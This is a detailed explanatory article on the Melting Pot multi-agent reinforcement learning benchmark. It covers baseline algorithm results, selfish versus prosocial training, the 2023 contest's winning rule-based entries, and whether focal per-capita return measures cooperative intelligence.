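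V-MPO uses the same kind of network but limits how far the policy can move from a recent copy of itself. It shifts the policy towards the actions whose results most exceeded the critic's predictions. In 2021 it had the best results on many single-agent benchmarks.

OPRE, short for "options as responses", is the only one of the three designed for games with several agents. It learns 16 component policies, called options, and mixes them much as the puppet bots do. The puppet bots follow a goal from a script, but OPRE sets the weights of the mix from its own observations. During training, it also learns a second set of weights that depend on what the other players see. In Running With Scissors, for example, the second set might favour a paper-collecting option when the opponent is collecting rock. The agent learns to make the first set match the second, so that in the test it can choose a suitable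 response from its own observations alone. This should help with strangers, as long as one of the 16 options suits them.

The *prosocial* variants use the same algorithms but replace each player's reward with the average for all $N$ players:

$$r_i^{\text{shared}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j.$$

When each player receives the group's average reward, every apple eaten in Clean Up gives each of the seven players a seventh of a point. In a zero-sum game, the average reward is always zero, so it gives agents nothing to learn from.

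Every agent trained for $10^9$ steps, or a million episodes of 1,000 steps. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues did one training run per game and took the algorithms' settings from earlier publications. In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues did three runs per game and tuned the settings on a few of the games, judging them by returns in self-play and by how well exploiters learned, without looking at the generalization scores.

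### A reversed ranking

In 2021, V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and then A3C. In 2022, A3C, under a new name, came first, V-MPO second and OPRE last.

The 2021 averages already concealed large differences between games. These are returns for selfish agents in four of that year's scenarios:

| Scenario (2021) | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| King of the Hill, one agent with unfamiliar teammates | −44.6 | −12.2 | **402.4** |
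| Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, with bots that run only the first cycle | 62.5 | **165.7** | 118.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, visiting seven grudge-holders | **52.3** | 46.8 | 33.3 |
| Territory: Rooms, eight agents with one aggressor | **186.4** | 158.0 | 128.0 |

According to Leibo and colleagues, the three algorithms performed about equally well in mixed-motive games, but V-MPO did best in competitive ones such as King of the Hill. A different algorithm might therefore have come first in a suite with fewer competitive games.

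Agapiou and colleagues think ACB rose mainly because of *PopArt*, a component that deals with differences in the size of rewards. In 2021 A3C agents earned about 4 points per episode among themselves in Pure Coordination and 236 in Territory: Rooms. If the critic's prediction is 10 per cent too high, the error is about 0.4 points in the first game and 24 in the second. Larger errors cause larger changes to the network, so a learning rate that works in one game can be far too high or too low in the other. The same problem can arise within one game as agents improve and their rewards grow.

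PopArt keeps a running average $\mu$ of the returns and a running measure $\sigma$ of their spread. The critic then predicts a rescaled number $n$, which PopArt converts back into points:

$$V = \sigma n + \mu.$$

Updating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would normally distort the critic's learned predictions. If $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 5$, an output of $n = 2$ means 20 points. If $\mu$ then rises to 15 and $\sigma$ to 10, the same output would mean 35. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the critic's last layer at the same time, so that its output becomes 0.5 and the prediction stays at 20.

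Only V-MPO had PopArt in 2021. ACB and OPRE gained it in 2022, and V-MPO lost its lead, which fits the hypothesis. But OPRE fell to last place despite having PopArt. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that PopArt may have helped ACB more, that the new scenarios may be harder for OPRE, or that a change of hardware may have affected the algorithms differently. They had also simplified OPRE's critic, which received a separate description of each of the other players in 2021 but only the average of those descriptions in 2022. In a sixteen-player game, averaging must lose a lot of detail about who is doing what.

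The hypothesis is plausible but could easily be only part of the explanation. The scenarios, bots, hardware and settings all changed between the two versions, and Agapiou and colleagues do not report a test of ACB without PopArt. They warn readers not to judge the algorithms by the ranking, because they had not tuned each one carefully or tried to get the best possible results. They describe the scores as a "reasonable performance ballpark" for off-the-shelf methods.

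### Selfish and prosocial agents

Clean Up is the clearest success for prosocial training. In 2021, selfish agents playing with each other averaged 0.0 points under all three algorithms. Prosocial agents averaged 36.9 with A3C, 72.8 with OPRE and 188.6 with V-MPO. Unlike a selfish agent, a prosocial one earns a share of every apple its cleaning makes possible, whoever eats it.

Sharing rewards also makes learning harder, and Leibo and colleagues give two reasons. The first is *credit assignment*, or working out which actions led to a reward. When one player eats an apple, a prosocial player facing a wall on the other side of the map gets the same reward, so the algorithm may strengthen whatever the idle player was doing. With seven or sixteen players, most of an agent's reward has little to do with its own recent actions.

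The second is the "lazy agent" problem. Suppose one agent becomes good at a task before its partner does. The partner's clumsy attempts to help mostly get in the way and reduce their shared reward. The partner therefore learns to do nothing and never becomes competent.

These problems can be severe. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, selfish OPRE agents averaged 237.9 points among themselves, while prosocial OPRE agents averaged 5.1. Prosocial agents are trained to maximize this average, so they would have done far better on their own objective if they had learned to behave as the selfish agents did.

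In other games prosocial agents learned to cooperate very well with one another, but could not do the same with strangers. Leibo and colleagues' results for OPRE in Stag Hunt are a striking example:

| Other players in Stag Hunt (2021) | Random agent | Selfish OPRE | Prosocial OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own population | 1.2 | 29.5 | **41.6** |
| Seven bots that hunt stag | 2.7 | **34.1** | 16.4 |
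| Seven bots that hunt hare | 1.3 | **26.4** | 2.4 |
| Six grudge-holders (two agents visiting) | 4.0 | **40.4** | 27.7 |

Leibo and colleagues explain such results by saying that prosocial agents learn only to cooperate, so defectors can exploit them. This fits the third row, since a player who hunts stag with a hare hunter gets nothing. It doesn't explain the second row, where the bots always cooperate but the prosocial agent still earned less than half as much as the selfish one.

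The way Melting Pot scores visitors may be part of the reason. In an eight-player game, a prosocial agent's own return makes up only an eighth of what it learned to maximize, so it loses little if it leaves most of the hunting to others. When it visits seven bots alone, its own return is the entire score. In resident mode, by contrast, the score is an average over most of the players, which is much closer to the goal of prosocial training. Prosocial agents should then do relatively better as residents than as visitors, and the 2021 results for V-MPO mostly follow this pattern:

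| Scenario (2021) | Focal players | Selfish V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest: Partnership, aggressive bots | 14 of 16 | 24.8 | **49.5** |
| The same game and kind of bot | 10 of 16 | 38.7 | **52.1** |
| The same game and kind of bot | 4 of 16 | **102.4** | 52.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative bots | 6 of 8 | 10.8 | **13.8** |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting bots | 6 of 8 | **7.0** | 6.2 |
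| Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative bots | 1 of 8 | **21.3** | 6.0 |

Some of the selfish agents' lead as visitors also reflects a willingness to exploit cooperative strangers, which focal per-capita return rewards.

The 2022 results were more favourable to prosocial training in these games. Selfish agents still had the higher average across the suite, but Agapiou and colleagues report that prosocial agents did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, and the Open and Partnership versions of Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, prosocial agents were again the only ones to do significantly better than random play.

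The change in Stag Hunt may be partly due to the choice of scenarios. In 2021, every Stag Hunt scenario with bots had one or two focal players out of eight. The 2022 version added scenarios with five focal players and a two-player game in which an agent's own return makes up half of the shared reward. Both changes should help prosocial agents, but nobody has tested how much of the improvement they explain.

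Agapiou and colleagues conclude that to do well across the whole suite, agents would need to balance self-interest and prosociality according to the situation. Neither kind of training directly requires this, because each agent has one fixed objective and, in self-play, meets only others with the same one.

### Progress in training without progress in the test

Agapiou and colleagues saved copies of their agents at intervals during training and tested each copy in the scenarios. Their learning curves therefore show both how well the agents do among themselves and how well they would do with unfamiliar co-players if training stopped at that point.

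The 2021 returns give approximate start and end points for such curves, because an untrained agent acts more or less at random. During a billion steps of training, the prosocial OPRE agents' return in Stag Hunt rose from about 1.2 to 41.6 when they played among themselves, as they did in training, but only from about 1.3 to 2.4 when they played with seven hare hunters.

Selfish agents can have the same problem. In Rationalizable Coordination, the colour-matching game with unequal rewards, A3C's return in self-play rose from about 0.2 to 12.6. When one of these agents joined seven bots that had settled on the second-best colour, it scored 1.3. An exploiter scored 6.4 with the same bots, so a much better response was possible. The A3C agent did badly because it had learned one convention and could not switch to another, not because the bots were trying to take advantage of it.

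### Games that stayed near random

In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues found scores very close to those of random play in three groups of games: Collaborative Cooking, Running With Scissors, and Paintball: Capture the Flag. They describe this as a complete failure to generalize, but the 2021 results suggest that the causes differ between the groups.

In Collaborative Cooking, the 2021 agents never learned to serve soup even with familiar partners, so their low scores with unfamiliar ones are weak evidence about their social skills.

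The other two games are zero-sum, so self-play returns average zero however well the agents play and cannot show whether they learned anything. The exploiters' scores show that better play was possible. In one Capture the Flag scenario from 2021, a single focal agent joined three unfamiliar teammates. The best of the ordinary agents averaged −3.7 points, and the exploiter averaged 5.7. When four focal agents met four bots that always played scissors, the best ordinary return was 0.09 per agent, compared with 0.66 for the exploiter. Collecting rock beats these bots, but the ordinary agents had never faced such predictable opponents.

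### Later algorithms

Many later papers use Melting Pot's games without its test scenarios. *CoDreamer* (2024) reports better results than a standard algorithm in Daycare, Coop Mining and two kitchens, but states that it excludes the test scenarios because its subject is cooperation among agents that train together. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) gives one version of its method 100 per cent in Clean Up, a cooking game and Bach or Stravinsky. These scores apparently come from the training games, and 100 per cent means only that no other method in the comparison did better. Confusingly, both papers call the games themselves "scenarios".

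Three later papers test different things, so their results are not directly comparable with the scores from 2021 and 2022. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five games and tests them on a sixth, whereas the official protocol keeps the game the same and changes the players. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a two-player version of Coop Mining. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) tests whether an agent's behaviour reveals which of ten personalities it is supposed to have. In Clean Up, the correct personality was the best match 69 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

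Scores on the official scenarios exist for entries to the 2023 contest, which *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses, and for a few newer algorithms. *RPM* (2022) tries to prevent overfitting by storing the agents' earlier policies, sorted by the returns they achieved. During training, agents sometimes load one of these policies, so the group practises with both weak and strong players.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Distillation*, point out a limit of this approach. A group's history contains only habits that the group has had at some point. If it has always preferred dove in the game of Chicken, old copies of its members won't prepare it for hawks. Their method, BiDist, therefore creates practice partners that behave differently. A second set of policies $\pi_\phi$ plays some of the seats during training, alongside the learning policies $\pi_\theta$. The method measures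 how much the two differ:

$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\left( \pi_{\theta_i} \,\|\, \pi_{\phi_i} \right) \right].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. Every five rounds of training, BiDist updates the practice partners, alternating between reducing $L$, so that they imitate the learning agents, and increasing it, so that they come to prefer other actions. The updates that increase $L$ use a learning rate a hundred times smaller, because partners that diverged too far would become useless.

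Feng and colleagues tested BiDist and five other methods on the first five official scenarios of five games, with three training runs each. Here are the averages for each game, leaving out a method called RandNet that came last in 23 of the 25 scenarios:

| Method | Pure Coordination | Coop Mining | Chicken | Coins | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (standard algorithm) | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
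| OPRE | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Self-play with past versions | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| RPM | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| BiDist | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

BiDist was the best method in 22 of the 25 scenarios. Practising with past versions, as RPM does, helped in Pure Coordination but not reliably elsewhere, and over all five games the standard algorithm averaged 0.66 against RPM's 0.57. In Pure Coordination, BiDist's performance fell to about RPM's level when Feng and colleagues removed the updates that push the partners away. This suggests that the unfamiliar preferences account for most of BiDist's advantage, at least in that game.

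Feng and colleagues rescaled the returns using only the six methods in the comparison, so the best of the six scores 1.00, and the zero usually comes from RandNet. BiDist's near-perfect scores therefore don't show that it has nearly solved these games, and without an exploiter or raw returns, there is no way to tell how much it could still improve. This matters especially in Coins, where the 2022 agents had high normalized scores without having learned to cooperate.

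In 2022 Agapiou and colleagues called Melting Pot "far from a solved problem", with room for improvement in the vast majority of scenarios. This was accurate for small networks trained with the algorithms of the time. BiDist's 2025 scores show progress over some of those algorithms in five games, but they are not enough to determine whether the description still holds for those games, and they do not cover the rest of the suite.

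## The 2023 contest and how its entrants won

The scores Agapiou and colleagues published in 2022 came from general-purpose algorithms that nobody had tuned closely to any one game. A public contest in 2023 attracted people willing to tune agents for four of the games. Eight teams beat the best published baseline. The winning agents used hand-written rules and no learning, and some of the rules served only to help the agents recognize one another.

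### How the contest worked

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, organized the contest with researchers from MIT and Google DeepMind for NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference. The organizers say in the foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* that they want to advance "cooperative intelligence", an agent's ability to achieve its goals with many kinds of partner in ways that also promote social welfare. Trivedi and colleagues report that the contest drew over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. The top three teams won $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000.

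Each team submitted one focal population for each of four games: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms and the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. A population could consist of copies of a single policy. As elsewhere in Melting Pot, players could communicate only through their actions.

The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
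|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During development, teams could study the code of the public scenarios and submit two entries a day. During the ten-day practice phase, they also received scores on three held-out scenarios per game and could still change their agents. For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best result counted. "Above the best baseline" means an average above 1.0 on the contest's scale. Eight teams achieved this in each phase, but they were not necessarily the same teams each time.

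The 12 scenarios from the practice phase also counted in the final, where they made up almost a quarter of the test. A team that submitted twice a day could have compared up to 20 versions of its agents on those scenarios, although it never saw the bots' code.

AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* let entrants design agents however they liked, as long as the agents did not contact anything outside the test. The contest described in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) was much stricter. It prohibited controllers that switch between policies on hand-written conditions, as well as hand-made rewards for particular objects. Those rules would have excluded all five leading Melting Pot entries described below.

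### The winning entry

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program for each game. The programs plan routes with *breadth-first search*, which checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The first route it finds is therefore the shortest. In every game except the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents also avoid squares that a background player could zap.

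An agent has to know which players are background players to follow that rule, and the image doesn't label them. The distinction also matters for scoring, because the focal players' average rises when an agent takes a wall from a background player but not when it takes one from another focal player.

In Territory: Rooms, the agents identify one another by their opening moves. All focal players run the same program, which begins with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the beam that claims walls. If a visible neighbour's action doesn't match the sequence at that step, the agent classifies it as a background player.

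An agent can't identify every player from the opening, because it can usually see only four of the other eight at the start. The team therefore added a greeting for later meetings. When two players first see each other, each must fire the claiming beam, and one that doesn't is a background player.

Bots also fire this beam to claim walls, so a bot could give the greeting by accident. The program therefore counts shots and treats anyone seen firing more than eight times as a bot, because focal players use the beam only to signal to players they have not seen before, and there are only eight other players in the game.

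Once the agents have identified which players are background players, each goes to the nearest reachable wall that is unclaimed or belongs to a background player. From step 70, or earlier if a background player breaks in, it also destroys walls to reach more territory and tries to get background players within range of its zapping beam. Players must wait after each zap before firing again, so the agent tracks when its opponents last fired and attacks during the delay. When it is injured or waiting to fire again itself, it retreats to the reachable area farthest from any background player it can see.

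### Dividing the work in Clean Up

The recognition signal in Clean Up also determines who cleans the river. All the focal players first walk to the west wall and stand side by side. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the rest go to eat apples. A player that has not reached the wall by then, perhaps because another player blocked it, becomes an extra cleaner.

Each cleaner leaves the river to eat if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has recently seen enough other players in the water. One cleaner's threshold is two others, and the other's is three. If a single bot joins them, each cleaner sees two others, so only the one with the lower threshold leaves. If both thresholds were two, both cleaners would leave together. When four bots are cleaning, both thresholds are met and all the focal players can eat. A cleaner in the orchard returns to the river after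 three steps without seeing an apple.

This is a good way to avoid Melting Pot's penalty for a fixed division of labour. Marlshmallows' agents are identical until the episode starts, so the group can still end up with two cleaners whichever copies the test picks.

A team called monkey_king independently arrived at a very similar scheme. Its agents form a line along the river, in order of arrival, and at step 30 they assign jobs according to how many of them there are:

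| Focal players in line | Marlshmallows | monkey_king |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two cleaners who may leave | One cleaner who may leave, one eater |
| 3 | Two cleaners who may leave, one eater | One permanent cleaner, two eaters |
| 4 or more | Two cleaners who may leave, the rest eaters | One permanent cleaner, one who may leave, the rest eaters |

The line therefore also tells monkey_king's agents something that the test keeps from them, which is the number of focal players in the scenario.

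### Simpler rules in the other two games

Marlshmallows' program for Allelopathic Harvest is much less subtle. Each agent goes to the nearest ripe berry. If it can't see one, it replants the nearest berries of other colours as red, and it zaps any green player that comes within range on the way. (The team also submitted a version that prefers green.) The agent never checks which colour is already most common in the field, so among bots that plant green it keeps working against the local convention.

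In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents do not try to recognize one another. They collect red objects, which stand for defection, and take green ones only if no red ones are in sight. After picking up two of either colour, an agent heads for the nearest available player. Each player starts with one object of each colour, so collecting two red ones makes it count as cooperating with probability 0.25. When two such players meet, each earns about 1.69 points. They would have earned about 2.69 each if both had collected two green objects.

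That loss probably helps to explain why the contest's winner came out worst in the Prisoner's Dilemma when Trivedi and colleagues profiled the capabilities of eight entries. The winner did well at visiting strangers, defence and flexibility. One low-ranked team was the best of the eight in Allelopathic Harvest.

### Other leading entries

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the methods of four more of the top six teams. These methods range from complete sets of rules to agents that learned nearly everything they did, but even the agents that learned relied on a good deal of human design.

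Like the winners, monkey_king wrote rules for every game. The team's program reads the colour of a few chosen pixels in each square of the image, which is enough to tell what is there and, if it is a player, which way the player is facing. The rules use this description instead of the image.

Its agents are more patient than Marlshmallows'. In Territory: Rooms, they paint their own walls first, then keep watch from the middle of the room. If a neighbour paints one of their walls, they repaint it and claim the neighbour's walls too. If somebody starts to break in, they wait beside the damaged wall and zap the intruder. They start taking unclaimed walls next door at step 100, but wait until step 200 to invade rooms that look mostly unclaimed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they try to cooperate until other players have repeatedly defected on them, and then they defect too.

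The runner-up was rookie, a team of students at Xiamen University that combined learning with built-in strategies. Qin, Deng and Deng describe the method in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* (2024). They took images from 1,000 random moments of play and had people label what was in each square. A network trained on these labels converts each image into a list of objects, which a second network with a memory uses to choose actions.

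They trained this second network by *value decomposition*, a method for working out how much each player contributed to a shared reward. Each player $i$ has its own estimate $Q_i$ of how good an action $u^i$ is, given its history $\tau^i$ of observations and actions. The method adds these up:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\tau, u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(\tau^i, u^i).$$

Training adjusts the individual estimates until their sum predicts the whole group's reward. If the group reliably earns 6 more points when one player cleans, that player's estimate for cleaning has to rise by about 6, even though the cleaner ate nothing. After training, each player picks the action with its own highest estimate. Since the total is a sum, these choices also maximize it.

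The team's agents practised with a few simple bots. In Clean Up, for example, four learners played beside one selfish bot. The agents also received penalties in that game for standing about in open ground, in an empty orchard or by a clean river. In Territory: Rooms, focal players recognised one another by a built-in opening in which they paint only the middle of the wall on each of their four sides. Qin and colleagues report that the entry stood out in both games.

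The team did badly in Allelopathic Harvest because its software had red and blue swapped, an error it discovered on the last day of the contest. A player's colour depends on what it last planted, and the team wanted to use colour to identify focal players. Once the whole field was one colour, focal players would turn themselves blue, which no other player had reason to do, so that they would not zap one another by accident.

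### Learning from hand-made rewards

The team Tess-v1 relied on *reward shaping*, which means guiding learning with pseudorewards like those used to train the bots. It trained its agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, and with PopArt, the component that rescales rewards of different sizes. For Allelopathic Harvest, it used two sets of rewards in succession:

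| Event | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a berry of any colour | +1 | +1.25 |
| Replanting a berry as red | +1 | +1 |
| Replanting a berry as another colour | −1 | −1 |
| Removing a player that plants another colour | +1 | +0.5 |
| Removing a player that plants red | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With the first set of rewards, the agents zapped too much, so the team lowered the reward for zapping and raised the reward for eating. Self-play also did not work with these rewards. After a while every agent planted red, which left nobody to punish, and the agents unlearned the value of zapping. The team then filled eight of the sixteen seats, and later twelve, with players that acted at random, so that somebody was always planting the wrong colour.

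Cleaning earns no reward in Clean Up, so Tess-v1 added one. Its training software recorded each cleaner's actions over the last ten steps and used this record to reward the cleaners whenever any player ate an apple. The agents therefore learned where cleaning helped apples grow, instead of firing the cleaning beam at random.

MeltingTeam's agents learned more independently. The team used actor-critic algorithms with PopArt, as Agapiou and colleagues had, and many of its agents shared one network. To make self-play less uniform, the team randomly assigned agents prosocial or antisocial *personas* at the start of each episode. When the group's average reward was high, prosocial agents gained reward and antisocial agents lost it. The same group could then provide both helpful and hostile partners, so nobody had to build bots.

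This team also adjusted the rewards for each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gave agents 3 points for mutual cooperation and nothing for any other outcome, which removed the incentive to defect. The team believed the ideal strategy was to cooperate with focal players and defect against everyone else. It settled for cooperating with everybody because it saw no easy way to tell from images which players were focal.

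MeltingTeam trained for Territory: Rooms in stages of increasing difficulty. One agent first learned to break walls and claim rooms while the other eight players stood idle. Two copies of that agent then learned to expand while defending themselves against each other. A last stage with three or four learners improved results only marginally.

Several of the team's other ideas did not work:

- Letting the critic see the whole game during training slowed learning without a clear benefit.
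- Adding the bots from the public scenarios did not help much and made training slower.
- Switching between scenarios from one episode to the next made training unstable, because the size of the rewards varied so much. Rescaling the rewards did not solve this.
- The team abandoned a method for learning better summaries of the images after running into problems with the code.

The team blamed the slowdown on difficulties with its own implementation, and it was working to a deadline, so the second item doesn't show that practice with the bots is useless.

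In Allelopathic Harvest, four of these five teams built a preference for planting red into their agents or rewards. MeltingTeam had wanted to reward whichever colour was dominant, but ran out of time to implement this. Most of the leading entries did not have to adapt to a local convention because their teams had chosen a colour in advance.

### Why hand-written rules did so well

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the winners' success mainly to repeated adjustment. The rules of the four games are easy to understand, so a developer could watch an episode, see an agent do something foolish, change the agent's rule that caused it and try again. AIcrowd's timetable allowed about eleven weeks for this, from the end of August to mid-November. A team that trained its agents through rewards could spot the same mistake, but had to guess which change to the rewards would correct it, then retrain the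 agents and hope that nothing else got worse.

The entries suggest two further reasons. First, written rules aren't lost through disuse. Tess-v1's agents forgot how to punish green planters once there were none left in training, but "zap green players" stays in Marlshmallows' program however rarely it applies. Second, a recognition signal is easy to write by hand but hard to learn. An agent gains nothing from performing an odd sequence of moves until the others have learned to respond to it, and they gain nothing from learning that unless they also meet strangers who behave differently, which doesn't happen in ordinary self-play. Even rookie, whose agents did learn, wrote its signals by hand.

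The organizers think trained agents might have had the advantage if the games had been more complex or their rules harder to work out. Results from a larger 2022 contest offer some support for this. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes that contest, which used Neural MMO, a game in which 16 teams of eight agents explore, forage and fight on a large map. Rule-based entries worked well early on, but learned ones caught up, and did so sooner in the stages with stronger opponents. Chen and colleagues conclude that rules are quick to get working but don't scale as well against complex opponents.

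This is only partial support, because the opponents became harder from stage to stage while the game stayed the same, and the top five entries still ranged from rule-based to fully learned. But the comparison suggests that the rule-writers in Melting Pot were helped by facing bots that never changed in response to the entrants. Neural MMO's main track matched entrants against one another's latest submissions, so a rule that exploited last week's opponents could fail this week.

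Language models have since made rules much easier to write, which weakens the case for expecting learned policies to win in more complicated games. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote Python programs for a ten-player version of Clean Up and revised them three times after seeing the results. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the group's reward per step rose from 0.45 on the first attempt to 2.75. A simple learning algorithm scored −0.16, though it was too basic to represent what modern reinforcement learning can do. The best programs changed the number of cleaners according to how polluted the river was, much as Marlshmallows' cleaners come and go.

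But Gallego's programs had an easier task than the contest entries, because they could see the entire map and played only with copies of themselves. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) explains that, in the same approach, each copy also receives its own ID number, so one program can assign some copies to clean and others to harvest. Marlshmallows' agents had to line up at a wall to get that information.

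## What a high score shows about cooperation

AIcrowd told entrants to the 2023 contest that success "requires demonstrating true cooperative intelligence", but the contest ranked them by focal per-capita return, which leaves out the bots' returns. High-scoring agents were often bad for the players they met, and much of the evidence for this comes from the organizers themselves. When Trivedi and colleagues announced the contest, they said they also wanted to see what solutions current definitions of cooperative intelligence would lead to.

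### The definition and the condition it needs

Under the organizers' definition, a cooperatively intelligent agent must both reach its own goals and promote social welfare across many environments and partners. Trivedi and colleagues include welfare because social skills can also serve bad ends. For example, an agent that can credibly commit to a peace agreement can probably also make a credible threat.

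They measure the social welfare of a game $\mathcal{M}$ as the sum of all $N$ players' expected returns:

$$w(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M}).$$

Cooperative intelligence then gets a formula of its own:

$$CI(F) = \int \bar{R}(F(\mathcal{M}) \mid S)\, dP(S).$$

$F$ is a training method, $F(\mathcal{M})$ is the focal population it produces, and $P$ determines how much each scenario $S$ counts. The formula gives the average focal per-capita return and has no term for welfare. A high score therefore shows that agents promoted welfare only if focal players can't do well in the chosen scenarios without promoting it.

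Trivedi and colleagues state a weaker condition. They chose scenarios in which an agent *can* achieve its goals while promoting welfare, but the agent might still do even better by reducing welfare, as happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives the points from 50 encounters between a focal player and one bot, assuming pure choices and the full payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1.

| Bot | Focal player | Focal player's points | Bot's points | Sum |
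|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | **250** | 0 | 250 |
| Defects forever after one defection | Always cooperates | **150** | 150 | 300 |
| Defects forever after one defection | Always defects | 54 | 49 | 103 |
| Always defects | Always cooperates | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Always defects | Always defects | **50** | 50 | 100 |

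Whichever of these two plans earns the focal player more also produces the larger combined payoff only when the bot holds grudges. Three of the game's six public scenarios used bots that hold grudges. Two used bots that cooperate unconditionally, and a high score against those bots is a sign of exploitation.

The remaining scenario used unconditional defectors. A focal player that cooperates with them raises the sum to 250 but gets nothing itself. That isn't cooperative intelligence either, because the agent fails to achieve its own goals. Trivedi and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate without being too easy to exploit. This scenario tests how easy they are to exploit, which is reasonable, but a good result isn't evidence that an agent promotes welfare.

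### Gains at the bots' expense

Trivedi and colleagues compared the average returns of the focal players and the bots for the top 12 teams. Teams with high focal returns often had low background returns, and the problem was especially severe for hand-written rules. They attribute this to the agents overfitting to the focal score and to cooperation within their own group.

In one video of a territory game, two focal players worked together to eliminate the only bot and then shared the territory. Trivedi and colleagues present this as antisocial, but whether it was depends partly on the bot. In one public scenario for Territory: Rooms, the lone bot is an aggressor, so removing it could be self-defence, while in another it does nothing. Eliminating the bot raises the focal score in both cases.

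Adding up everyone's returns would not have helped much here. A wall pays whoever owns it, so when the killers take over their victim's walls, the sum falls only because some walls get destroyed and others stay unclaimed for a while. Other measures of welfare react more strongly. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, a paper about learning agents in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, reports three side by side: the sum, the lowest return of any agent, and *Nash welfare*. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) calculates the last of these, for games like these two, as

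$$NW = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(1 + R_i)\right) - 1,$$

with negative returns counted as zero. For a given sum, it is highest when all returns are equal. Here is how the measures compare in an invented example with two focal players and one bot:

| Measure | All three share the map | The focal players eliminate the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Focal players' returns | 60, 60 | 85, 85 |
| Bot's return | 60 | 5 |
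| Focal per-capita return | 60 | **85** |
| Sum of returns | 180 | 175 |
| Lowest return | 60 | 5 |
| Nash welfare | 60 | 34 |

The contest score rises by 42 per cent and the sum falls by only 3 per cent, but Nash welfare falls by 43 per cent. Trivedi and colleagues mention Nash welfare and the welfare of the worst-off player as alternatives to the sum, which they say they used for simplicity.

None of the contest's four games is zero-sum, so Agapiou and colleagues' argument for focal return, that total return is uninformative in zero-sum games, is weak here. The organizers could also have used background return in the ranking, since Leibo and colleagues had proposed it as a secondary measure two years earlier.

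A better defence is that some bots ought to earn less. If focal players stop a free rider from living off their work, its return falls, and most people would think that fair. Background return is therefore informative only alongside a description of the bots. A low value is a bad sign when the bots are helpful but could be a good sign when they are aggressors, and averaging over both kinds of scenario hides this difference.

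### Cooperation with one's own side

Several teams gave their agents ways to recognize one another, and some wanted those agents to treat outsiders worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the runner-up, rookie, wanted its agents to cooperate with each other but to cooperate only weakly with bots, or even defect on them. The team had no reliable way to tell its own agents from bots. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, rookie had each agent commit to cooperation or defection at the start and prevented defectors from starting an interaction, so two of its own defectors could never harm each other.

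A high score in resident mode doesn't necessarily show that agents cooperate with strangers, because a group that recognizes its own members can do well by cooperating internally and excluding the unfamiliar bots. Its score then shows that its members cooperate with copies of themselves, which self-play could have shown without any bots.

It isn't always harmful for focal players to recognize one another. In Clean Up, lining up by the river let them divide the work sensibly, and the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* notes that such coordination need not lead to an antisocial outcome. A car manufacturer might well want its cars to recognize one another at junctions, as long as they still gave way to everyone else.

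Scenarios with a single focal player would help separate the two abilities, because a lone visitor has no other focal player to signal to. If a team did well only when several of its agents were present, its success would probably depend on cooperation among them. The contest winner's advantage doesn't seem to depend entirely on such cooperation, since later analysis found that it was unusually good in visitor mode. But visitor mode can include several focal players, as in the Clean Up scenario where three join four bots, so this evidence is only suggestive.

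### Familiar scenarios and uneven results

The definition requires agents to do well with a wide range of others, but the secret final scenarios closely resemble the public ones. Success with new mixtures of the same kinds of bots therefore supports only a narrower claim, that agents do well with those kinds of bots. The resemblance is not a flaw in itself, since test sets elsewhere in machine learning usually resemble the training data too.

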